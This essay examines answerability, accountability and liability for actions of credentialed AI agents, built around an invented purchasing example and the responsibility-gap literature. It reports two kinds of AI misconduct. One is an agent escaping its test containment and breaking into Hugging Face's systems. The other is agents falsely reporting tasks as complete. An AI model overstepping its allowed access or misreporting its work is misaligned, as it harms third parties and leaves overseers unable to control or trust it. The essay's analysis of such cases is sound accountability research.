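# Who answers for the actions of AI agents that hold their own credentials

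## What does it mean to answer for something a software agent did?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling online services, spending money or changing files. Most agents that organisations now deploy run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, the software around it carries out an action with the tools available, and the model receives the outcome and plans again. An agent can send an order, read the supplier's reply and order something else if the item is out of stock, whereas a chatbot that drafts the order for a person to send has no such loop. Reid and colleagues use words like "plans" to describe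 how the software behaves, without implying that it understands or intends anything.

With older automation, such as a standing order at a bank, it is clear who is behind an action because a person fixed the amount, payee and date in advance. An AI agent receives a goal and generates the steps itself, so the person who set the goal may learn of a step only after it has happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in *Second Key Update* (2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, that agents could already make purchases, send emails and run code. They added that if an agent causes harm or breaks a rule, investigators have to find out which system did it and on whose authority.

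An agent's developer builds it, its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The deployer may also name a sponsor, a person in the organisation who must answer for that particular agent. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent uses for part of a task. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a human who acts for a principal, such as an estate agent selling a house; the term "legal agent" distinguishes that person from the software.

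An agent needs a credential to do anything in another organisation's systems, or in most of its deployer's own. A credential is data, such as a key or token, that software uses to prove its identity or authority to another system. A machine identity is an identifier, with credentials, that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, much as a staff account belongs to one employee. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the principles that already govern access for people. Identification establishes which user or program is requesting access, authentication verifies that identity, and authorisation determines what the user or program may do.

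Many people give an agent their own password. The system that the agent logs in to then cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agent security, warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it.

### Three orders for £4,800

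Suppose Mara, a purchasing manager, lets an agent place orders of up to £5,000 each. The agent uses a sub-agent to find suppliers, then places three orders of £4,800 with one supplier. Each order passes its credential check because the agent's credential is valid and the amount is under the limit. But company policy requires competing quotes for any purchase above £10,000. The orders total £14,400 and nobody obtained competing quotes, so together they break the policy.

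No single order is faulty. The first two came to £9,600, which was within the policy, and the third, for the same amount as each of the others, took the total over the limit. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, also invented for illustration, in *Compositional Policy Violations*. Their purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 in a day, and it makes three purchases of $90. They call this a cumulative sum violation, in which individually compliant actions together cross a threshold that no check covers. Someone has to add a check on the total, because even a more accurate check on single orders would not detect that the total is over the limit.

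That explains how the breach was possible, but not who owes an explanation for it. It is easy to confuse four relations to an action when answering that question.

### Causing, answering, being accountable, being liable

The agent placed the orders, the sub-agent found the suppliers, Mara gave the permission, and whoever configured the check made it look at one order at a time. All of them helped cause the £14,400, but causing something doesn't always mean having to answer for it. A flood that ruins a warehouse can't answer for the damage, because it has no reasons to give.

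A person is answerable for an action if someone else can rightly ask for the reasons behind it and the person must give them. A person can be answerable without having done anything wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates the obligation to explain and justify an action from blame, which becomes possible only if the explanation fails.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, say that answerability requires one party who is able and willing to reveal the reasons for an action and another who is entitled to request them. They also hold that delegating a task to software is itself a human action, so delegation alone does not end a person's responsibility. But it can leave that person unable to explain much. In their example, a human resources employee in a public body ranks job applicants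 with software that is unsuited to the post. She does not know this because she was poorly trained, and her managers press her to use the software. She can state truthfully why she relied on it, but Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable person should find her answer satisfactory, because she cannot explain why the software ranked the applicants as it did. And if the rejected applicant may question her but not her managers or the software's developer, the people with much of the responsibility never have to answer.

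Mara could be in a similar position. She can say why she gave an agent a £5,000 limit. That explains her decision to delegate, but not yet the agent's three orders to the same supplier.

Accountability also requires someone who can judge the answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) provides the usual starting definition, a relationship between an actor and a forum. Mark Bovens wrote the paper to assess the institutions of the European Union, and researchers have since applied his definition to AI. The forum is the person or body entitled to ask for an explanation, such as a manager, an auditor, a regulator or a court. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did. The forum can ask questions and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

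Scholars disagreed about whether the last element belongs in the definition. Some thought reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because this separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. Many ombudsmen, for instance, have no formal power to impose sanctions but still secure redress for complainants.

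This definition excludes two things that organisations often offer as accountability: transparency, and control that works only by directing conduct in advance. If Mara's company displayed every agent order on a screen that all staff could see, a forum might find the display useful, but no one would be obliged to explain an order to anyone in particular. The £5,000 limit restricts what the agent can do, but no one has to justify an order within it. A company could have both the display and the limit and still have no one who must account for the £14,400.

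An actor may also have to answer to a forum that is not its principal, as when a court or professional association judges someone who does not work for it. Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which one organisation faces several forums that want different information and apply different standards. In the example, an internal auditor would ask about the quotes, while a finance director might care more about whether £4,800 was a fair price.

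Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that accountability is a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. Knowing how to run a company doesn't make someone a director, and by the same reasoning an agent doesn't become the accountable actor by explaining why it placed an order. Institutions confer the status on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that no one can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. Part of this argument rests on current law, which legislatures could change. Reid and colleagues write that legal doctrine currently traces harm to a principal who has obligations and against whom others can seek a remedy.

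Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It often accompanies accountability, but either can exist without the other. Mara's company may have to pay the supplier £14,400 whether or not anyone can explain the orders, and the payment would satisfy the supplier but leave the auditor without an explanation. Conversely, Mara may owe her manager a full explanation without owing anyone money.

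### The five parts of an answer

A full answer for an agent's action has five parts: which agent acted, on whose authority, what it did, why, and whether it should have done it. The investigators Bengio and colleagues have in mind want the first two. An auditor looking into Mara's orders would want all five, and the evidence would come from three sources. The first is a credential, which is present when the agent acts. The second is a log, or audit record, which is a stored statement of who did what, when and under what authority that someone can examine later. The third is a person.

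| Part of the answer | What a credential can supply | What a log can supply | What a person can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The identity presented with the order, if the agent has its own | A link between that identity and each of the three orders | Confirmation of which agent the company set up under that identity |
| On whose authority? | The party that granted access, if the credential includes it | The date and terms of Mara's permission | What Mara meant to permit |
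| What did it do? | Only the limits on what it could do | Supplier, amount and time of each order, and so the total | A check against invoices and deliveries |
| Why? | Nothing | The agent's instructions, the sub-agent's results, any reasons the agent generated | Why Mara delegated the task, and on those terms |
| Should it have? | Only that each order was under £5,000 | Facts that bear on the judgement | The judgement itself, and a defence of it under questioning |

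The table assumes a sound credential and a complete log, but many real credentials and logs fall short. NIST points out that a simple fixed key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains a copy can use it. A company whose agent carries such a key can show that the key was presented when the orders went through, but it would need other evidence to show that Mara's agent presented it. Logs also have open problems. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie those actions back to a human authorisation.

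The hardest thing to establish from a record is why the agent acted as it did. The log might contain a message from the agent saying that this supplier had the shortest delivery time. That would be a reason for choosing the supplier but not for ordering three times, and the message may not reflect what actually produced the orders. The reason affects how serious the breach is. A human buyer who splits a £14,400 purchase to stay below a threshold has evaded the policy on purpose, while one who reorders twice because stock keeps running low may have broken it by accident, though the amounts and the supplier could be identical.

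A person has to judge whether the agent should have placed the orders, and answer for that judgement. Software can be programmed to compare £14,400 with £10,000, but someone still has to decide whether an urgent need excused the missing quotes, and whether Mara should have granted the permission at all. Requiring Mara to approve each order might not have solved this. NIST is doubtful about relying heavily on such approvals. People who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" out of habit, and the log then contains approvals that no one thought about. Even if Mara had been paying attention, she could have approved all three £4,800 orders one at a time without noticing the total.

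### Who must explain the £14,400?

Mara is the obvious candidate because she gave the agent its permission. But she may not have known that the check looked at orders one by one, and whoever configured the check may never have read the policy on quotes. The company, as the deployer, could answer as a whole. The developer might have to explain why the agent placed three orders instead of one, and the sub-agent may come from another firm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the same difficulty with agents that had broad access to computers. Its list of candidates includes the developers of the surrounding software and the model provider, as well as the agent's owner, whom people tend to hold responsible.

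Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands" and describes several ways in which forums deal with it. A court can hold the organisation to account for the collective outcome without first working out who did what. Alternatively, the person at the top answers to the outside world and then puts the same questions to subordinates. A disciplinary tribunal tries to establish what each individual contributed and judges them on that. A forum can also make any member answer for the whole group, but Bovens thinks this is fair only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet of ministers.

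The company would answer for the three orders under one of these approaches, and its chief executive would under another. Under the individual approach, Mara and the person who configured the check would each answer for a share. None of these approaches provides guidance for cases where every individual contribution turns out to have been reasonable.

It also matters who is asking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the person who grants an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. Here the people with a grievance might be rival suppliers who never heard about a £14,400 purchase they would otherwise have had a chance to quote for. They did not give the agent its permission and cannot see its log. Mara's manager can demand an explanation from her, but it is still an open question whether the rival suppliers can demand one from anybody, and who in the company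 would have to give it.

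## Does an agent's autonomy leave actions that no one can answer for?

Suppose that everyone connected with Mara's three orders acted reasonably. The £5,000 limit was sensible, the check worked as whoever configured it intended, and the developer built the agent competently. Some philosophers think that cases like this can contain a responsibility gap, where an action calls for someone to be responsible but no one fittingly is. If they are right, the rival suppliers may have a real grievance and nobody to take it to. Others deny that there is a gap, or think that it affects blame but not the duty to explain.

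### Matthias on machines that learn in use

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, who worked in a university computing centre, began with the way people already assign responsibility for machines. If a candle burns a house down during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The difference lies in what users can expect the product to do. A manual, or common knowledge in the case of a candle, tells them what to expect and so gives them control. Matthias thought that learning machines take this control away. His argument has five steps:

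1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
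4. For some actions of such machines, therefore, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.
5. Society cannot realistically give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

Matthias concluded that moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with the gap. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation. Even a proof that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run would not have helped anyone foresee this wait. Because the system learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

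Matthias wrote that calling a person responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. He applied the same control condition to both senses. He also thought statistical knowledge was no help in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by any one of them. Both claims can be challenged, since a person may owe an explanation for something she did not fully control, and she may be able to guard against a kind of error without foreseeing each instance.

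A purchasing agent differs from the lift because its language model usually does not change while the agent works. But Matthias also thought control is lost because software agents act out of their makers' sight, and because a machine's behaviour comes to depend more on its surroundings and less on its maker. Mara's agent chooses its next step partly from what suppliers' systems send back, which neither she nor the developer can know in advance. Matthias later emphasised power more than prediction, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

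### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error, and its orders were clear. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom to charge when an autonomous aircraft does it.

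The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If the system really is autonomous, it can also make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its selection. Sparrow also ruled out the machine itself, arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, that punishment requires suffering, and that no machine in existence or in prospect could suffer in a way that would move us.

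Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but not enough to be responsible for what they do. Matthias thought society would have to live with learning machines and adapt, but Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

Sparrow also wrote that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. That is a demand for answerability, but his case against holding anyone responsible is largely about punishment. He rules out the machine because it cannot suffer, and the officer because it would be unfair to punish him for the machine's choice. Neither argument shows that the officer cannot explain why he sent the weapon, what he knew about it and what limits he set.

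DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, rules out the machine as the party that answers, without using a theory of suffering. The argument resembles that of Nguyen and colleagues but concerns deterrence. An agent has no career or professional standing to lose, so the prospect of consequences cannot restrain it as it might restrain a human buyer tempted to split an order.

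### Four different gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argued that Matthias had described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a diagnostic system led her to a diagnosis. This is close to a gap in answerability, since no forum with power over the doctor is involved. A public accountability gap arises when a public body cannot explain a decision to citizens because the discretion has moved to programmers and contractors whose work is hard to scrutinise. An active responsibility gap exists before anything has gone wrong, when the people who design or use a system do not see that they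 have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

In Mara's case, one of these gaps can exist without another. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the £14,400, even though Mara can explain how she set the agent up. Or perhaps she deserves some blame for never asking how the check worked, but still cannot explain why the agent chose that supplier three times. If she worked for a city council, the case would also raise a question of public accountability.

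Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that machine learning is the root cause of responsibility gaps. Bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before it, through the problem of many hands. The two also warn against remedies that address one gap and leave the others open, as compensation schemes do. Software that shows how inputs led to outputs makes an explanation easier to give, but doesn't make anyone responsible for giving it.

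### The case against a responsibility gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Sceptics doubt that responsibility gaps exist, though they do not all reject the same premise. A second group accepts the gaps without much concern, and a third is concerned about them.

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejected the third, that nobody has enough control. He argued that a commander does control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied to Sparrow that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels, so there is no need to find one person who controlled everything.

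In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard comes closer to disputing the first premise, which makes responsibility depend on one strict kind of control. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he also considers how far people can hold machines responsible. Holding Mara's agent responsible might justify correcting or withdrawing it, but it would not give the auditor anyone to question.

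Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenged the step to the fourth premise. He argued that those who believe in gaps have not made clear when they occur, and that even if they do occur, it is not obvious why anyone should worry. Simpson and Müller share the second doubt. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame, provided that the risks are as low as is feasible and fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome because it may be a relief to let a machine choose when every option involves a serious moral loss. His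 argument does not apply to routine tasks such as buying supplies.

A simpler reply is that a human always starts the machine. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until someone presses a button. When a part is missing one day, the robots change the car's design to do without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program that allowed for such adaptation. But he grants that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole outcome. Starting a process makes someone one of its causes, but that alone doesn't show what she must answer for.

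An incident from July 2026 illustrates the sceptics' point. As DeBardeleben recounts, an agent being tested at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each step. But people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking techniques, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. On Matthias's account this looks like a responsibility gap, but those people still have their own decisions to explain, even if nobody foresaw any of the agent's actions.

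The sceptics have a strong case about Mara's orders too. No one needs to understand language models to foresee that an agent with a limit on each order, but none on the total, might place several orders. The company could have guarded against that. The gap argument is strongest when people took every reasonable precaution and the harm still occurred.

Even when no one is responsible for an outcome, someone may be responsible for the fact that no one is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a party as responsible for a bad outcome if it could have guaranteed avoiding it, whatever the others did. Suppose two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B decides knowing what A did. If A dumps, the fish die and neither factory is responsible under this definition.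 B could no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped anyway. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which the paper calls second-order responsibility.

With more parties, there can be a gap at the second order too, and so a need for a third. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in turn, the gap of order *n* is always empty, so at least one party is responsible at some level. This suggests looking early in the sequence, for instance at whoever in Mara's company let agents spend money before anyone had the job of watching the totals. The proof is a limited guide to real cases because it assumes each party acts only once and knows what came before, while Mara's agent acts repeatedly. It also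 doesn't guarantee that the responsible party is a person, since software can be one of the *n* parties.

### What it means to be open to a demand for reasons

Most of the dispute so far treats responsibility as a matter of control and blame. Angela Smith instead holds that a person is responsible for something if it makes sense to ask her to answer for it, by giving the reasons she takes to justify it. This covers attitudes as well as actions. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday did not choose to forget, but the friend can still ask her what the lapse shows about how much she values the friendship. For Smith, a person is responsible for what is connected to her judgement, whether or not she chose it.

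David Shoemaker thinks that Smith's account conflates three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns the quality of her judgement, and accountability concerns her regard for other people. If a human buyer places three orders with a friend's firm, the orders may show that he is disloyal to his employer, which is a matter of attributability. He can defend or give up his view that speed matters more than competition, so he is answerable for it. If he ignored the interests of the rival suppliers, they have grounds for anger, which is what Shoemaker means by accountability. Unlike Bovens's accountability, this does not require a forum. Smith has replied that the three are aspects of one thing, since in each case we can ask the person to justify herself.

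Both accounts have the same difficulty when an agent acts. Mara did not choose the supplier, so the choice did not reflect her character, her judgement or her regard for anyone, and it is unclear how she could give reasons for it.

In one sense, Mara can't answer for the agent's choice of supplier. If she reads out the agent's message that this supplier had the shortest delivery time, she is reporting the choice as a witness would. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* contrasts an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of events, with an answerable person, who explains what she saw as good in her own conduct. But Mara can still give reasons for her own part in the £14,400, including her decision to delegate and whether she looked at what the agent was buying. She can also say whether she now stands by the orders or wants to cancel them.

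### Tracking and tracing

Mara's answer will be better if her reasons shaped what the agent did. This is the idea behind meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven and, with Mecacci, recommends as a response to all four gaps. It has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The second, tracing, requires that for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do, and understands that others may legitimately call on her to answer for the system's behaviour.

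An agent can track some reasons and miss others. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux (2026) describe an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It turns down meetings, each time for a good reason, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it mostly turns away students who want supervision. The agent has responded to the reasons close to each decision and missed a more distant one, the leader's commitment to her students. Baum and colleagues add that the reasons that count are those that bind a person in her role, whether or not they motivate her. Mara, a purchasing manager, may care mainly about fast delivery, but her role gives her a reason to seek competing quotes.

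Her agent fails the tracking condition in this way because it responded to the limit on each order but not to the policy on quotes. The case may also fail the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to know both the policy and how the check worked. Mara may have known only the policy, and the person who configured the check may have known only how it worked. The company could easily have fixed this without any advance in AI by telling Mara how the check worked.

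### Answering without being at fault

Tracking and tracing are conditions to meet beforehand, so they do not settle who must answer if a company met them and something still went wrong. Kiener proposes what he calls strict moral answerability for that case. Under this view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not careless and had no bad intentions.

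Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has done everything right runs over and kills a child. Kiener holds that the driver is answerable, because he caused the death and because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The parents may ask him what happened, and he must reply. If it is already clear that he was not at fault, he can say briefly that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, and he may need to do little more than acknowledge his part or apologise.

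Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that we still have a reason to do something after we fail to do it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. Likewise, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after the accident as a reason to do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child and the family. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes, and does not claim that the argument is conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents but deny that he is responsible for the death, since decency alone might require him to speak to them.

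Shoemaker disagrees most sharply, saying explicitly that this driver is not answerable. He holds that a person answers for an outcome only if it reflects her judgement, which means that afterwards she either endorses her reason for acting or has grounds to change how she makes decisions. The careful driver has no grounds to change how he makes decisions. Shoemaker also argues that a person must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and that she lacks one if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener accepts this requirement but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident, but he had an earlier chance to take precautions against accidents in general, which is also a way of responding to the reasons against causing harm.

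Others in the debate dispute Matthias's treatment of statistics. Nobody could predict the particular half-hour wait that the lift system caused, but its makers knew it would make errors of that kind, so they had a chance to prepare for them.

Baum and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. A principal who lets an agent handle dozens of items an hour has deliberately given up control over single actions, so they ask whether she set suitable terms beforehand and kept them up to date, rather than whether she controlled each action. They call these terms a normative agenda, which states what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The principal writes the agenda, inspects the results of the agent's work under it, and revises it. Because her role obliged her to take these precautions, she must answer for harm of the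 kind they were meant to prevent, even if she took them faultlessly.

If the auditor asks Mara about the missing quotes, she might justify the orders by showing that an urgent shortage made them right. She might instead offer an excuse, conceding that the orders were wrong but showing that she could not reasonably have known about the weakness in the check. She might also say that enforcing the policy was never part of her role, or deny that the agent placed the orders. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise, but she is then open to blame.

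The word "caused" is a difficulty for Kiener's condition, because the lorry driver was at the wheel, whereas Mara only set the agent going. The condition covers her only if "caused" is read fairly broadly, and Kiener accepts that a broad reading covers many other people too. In an accident with a self-driving vehicle, he points to the engineers who wrote the control software, the testers, the compliance officers, the users and the designers of the interface. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility and that the real problem is how to deal with it. Baum and colleagues add that giving one person more responsibility does not leave less for the others, so Mara and the developer can each owe a full answer. That may be true in theory, but an auditor with five answerable people still has to decide whom to ask first, and each of them can point to the other four.

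### Four ways for the arrangement to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where things go wrong between the principal's intentions and her review of the results. The table applies them to the purchasing example. "Provider" is their term for the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could have produced the £14,400 | Who answers |
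|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal sets incomplete or unsuitable terms | Mara gave the agent a limit per order and never mentioned the policy on quotes | Mara |
| Translation | The system cannot turn her terms into something the agent can follow | Mara wrote the policy down, but the system could only store a limit per order | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the terms while it is working | The system stored the £10,000 threshold and the agent placed the third order anyway | The provider |
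| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the terms | Mara never looked at the orders, or the system gave her no usable way to see the total | Mara if she did not look; the provider if she could not see |

The first and last rows show that the same three orders could be Mara's failure or the provider's, depending on what she wrote in her instructions and what the system let her see. Compliance failures are well documented. *Agents of Chaos* reports experiments in which some agents said a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it was not.

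In a fifth case, neither Mara nor the provider did anything wrong. Suppose Mara included the policy, the system enforced it, and she reviewed the orders every day, but the supplier's system wrongly reported that the first order had been cancelled. The agent's running total stood at £9,600 after the third order, so it detected no breach, and the company ended up with £14,400 of goods. On the strict view, Mara still owes the auditor an answer, and she can give a good one.

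The scheme fits Mara's company less neatly than the table suggests. If a colleague in her company configured the check, he is neither the principal nor the provider. Baum and colleagues say that the deploying organisation has its own obligations, but they do not explain how these divide among its staff. They also limit their account to a single human principal, so it does not yet cover cases where the principal is an institution or where several people share the oversight. A sub-agent that answers to another firm would raise the same problem, and many real deployments have at least one of these features.

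### Unfairness, luck and the appearance of control

Under strict answerability, Mara owes an explanation for orders she did not choose, but she does not face a penalty for them. This is the reply to the objection that strict answerability brings back injustice, which was Matthias's central worry. Kiener contrasts his view with strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was. Under strict answerability, she can avert blame by showing that she took proper care.

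In practice the two are harder to keep apart. Mara's manager can ask for her reasons and also decides her pay, so an unconvincing answer may hurt her even if she did nothing wrong. Strict answerability is fair to her only if a good excuse ends the matter and she had a chance to take precautions. If her employer imposed the agent on her, with limits she could not change and a check she could not see, she had little of the opportunity Kiener describes. By his reasoning, the people who set those limits have more to answer for than she does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators often constrain what a principal can write into her terms.

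This reply does not meet Sparrow's demand for someone who could justly face trial for the killing of the surrendering soldiers, because the officer owes only an explanation. Baum and colleagues claim to close only the answerability gap, which concerns the duty to give an account. They leave compensation open and accept that nobody is to blame in the faultless case, so a culpability gap can remain.

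Luck raises a different problem. Suppose a second purchasing manager gives her agent the same instructions as Mara, but her stock never runs low and the agent orders only once. She was no more careful than Mara, but only Mara has £14,400 to explain. Baum and colleagues reply that a principal is answerable for whatever her agent does within the scope of her role, whether it turns out well or badly. Luck affects only whether she needs an excuse and whether she has one. This reply handles blame better than the burden of answering. Kiener's condition applies to people who have caused a harm, so only Mara has to face the auditor. A fair auditor would at least judge both sets of instructions by what the managers could have known when they wrote them, and would find the same weakness in each.

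The last objection is that all this could produce only the appearance of control. Mara could write a careful set of terms and sign a review form every Friday without ever reading an order. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach does not prevent this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. Someone can check whether the terms give reasons or only list rules, and whether the reviews looked at patterns across orders. Mara would also remain answerable however complete her paperwork was. If nobody can properly oversee a system, they conclude that the principal is obliged to put off using it. On this point they are close to Sparrow, who thought that no one should send a weapon if no one could be responsible for what it did.

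## Who is entitled to an answer, and what does the law require?

Even if Mara is morally answerable for the three orders, she may be legally free to ignore most of the people who ask about them. A legal right to an answer belongs to a particular forum, covers particular questions and binds a particular party. Five kinds of forum matter when an agent acts, and licensed professions also have their own disciplinary bodies.

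| Forum | What it may ask for | Whom it may ask | Main source of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | What happened on its behalf, and why | Its employees and other legal agents; the agent's developer, if their contract allows | Agency law, employment law and contracts |
| The other party to a transaction | Payment or performance, and sometimes whether it is dealing with software | The person or company that used the agent | Contract law and electronic commerce law |
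| The person affected by a decision | How an automated system contributed to the decision | The organisation responsible for the decision | In the EU, data protection law and the AI Act |
| A regulator | Documents and information within its remit | The developers and deployers it supervises | The statute that gives it its powers |
| A court | Evidence on the points that decide a claim | The parties, and sometimes outsiders | The rules of procedure and the law behind the claim |

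### The principal

If Mara had given the job to a human buyer, he would have been the company's legal agent, and the company could have required him to explain the orders. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law on people who act for others. Under it, a legal agent must pass on what he knows the principal, the party he acts for, would want to know, and must account for the money he handles. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person agrees that another person shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents.

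DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both parties must be persons who can hold rights and owe duties. Companies and governments qualify, but software does not. The law treats a program that enters into transactions as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Mara's AI agent therefore owes the company no explanation, but Mara and the colleague who configured the check do, because as employees they are legal agents of the company.

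A company may find it harder to disclaim responsibility for a tool than for an employee. An employer may escape liability for an accident that a driver causes on a "frolic", a detour that has nothing to do with the job. DeMott sees no equivalent for a program. If it malfunctions, even in ways its designer and user did not anticipate, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other faulty instrument.

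DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that worked within fixed constraints, but an AI agent, unlike a fax machine, can choose a supplier. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that agency law and the economic theory behind it still help to identify what can go wrong, such as an agent having information that its principal lacks. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, monitoring and incentives, will work. A principal can watch a human buyer and reward him for good purchases, but these methods may fail with software that acts very fast and whose decisions nobody can interpret. The company has a right to hear what Mara knows, though she may know very little about why the agent ordered three times.

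The developer probably knows more about how the AI agent works, but selling software to the company does not by itself make the developer the company's legal agent. What the developer must explain depends largely on the contract. A company that did not bargain for access to records, or for help with an investigation, may have no right to either.

### The other party to the transaction

The supplier mainly wants its £14,400. Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. UETA calls a program an "electronic agent" if it can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each action. The name is misleading, because the official commentary describes such a program as the tool of the person who uses it. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two electronic agents can form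 a contract even if no individual knew of their actions, so a buyer there could not refuse to pay merely because no human had seen the orders.

Mara's company also could not easily rely on its own policy about quotes. DeMott recounts a case from 1917 in which Thomas Edison's company let a legal agent hire singers only on the condition that their pay depended on ticket revenue. He hired them on ordinary terms and never mentioned the condition. The court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. A supplier that had never heard of the £10,000 threshold would be in much the same position.

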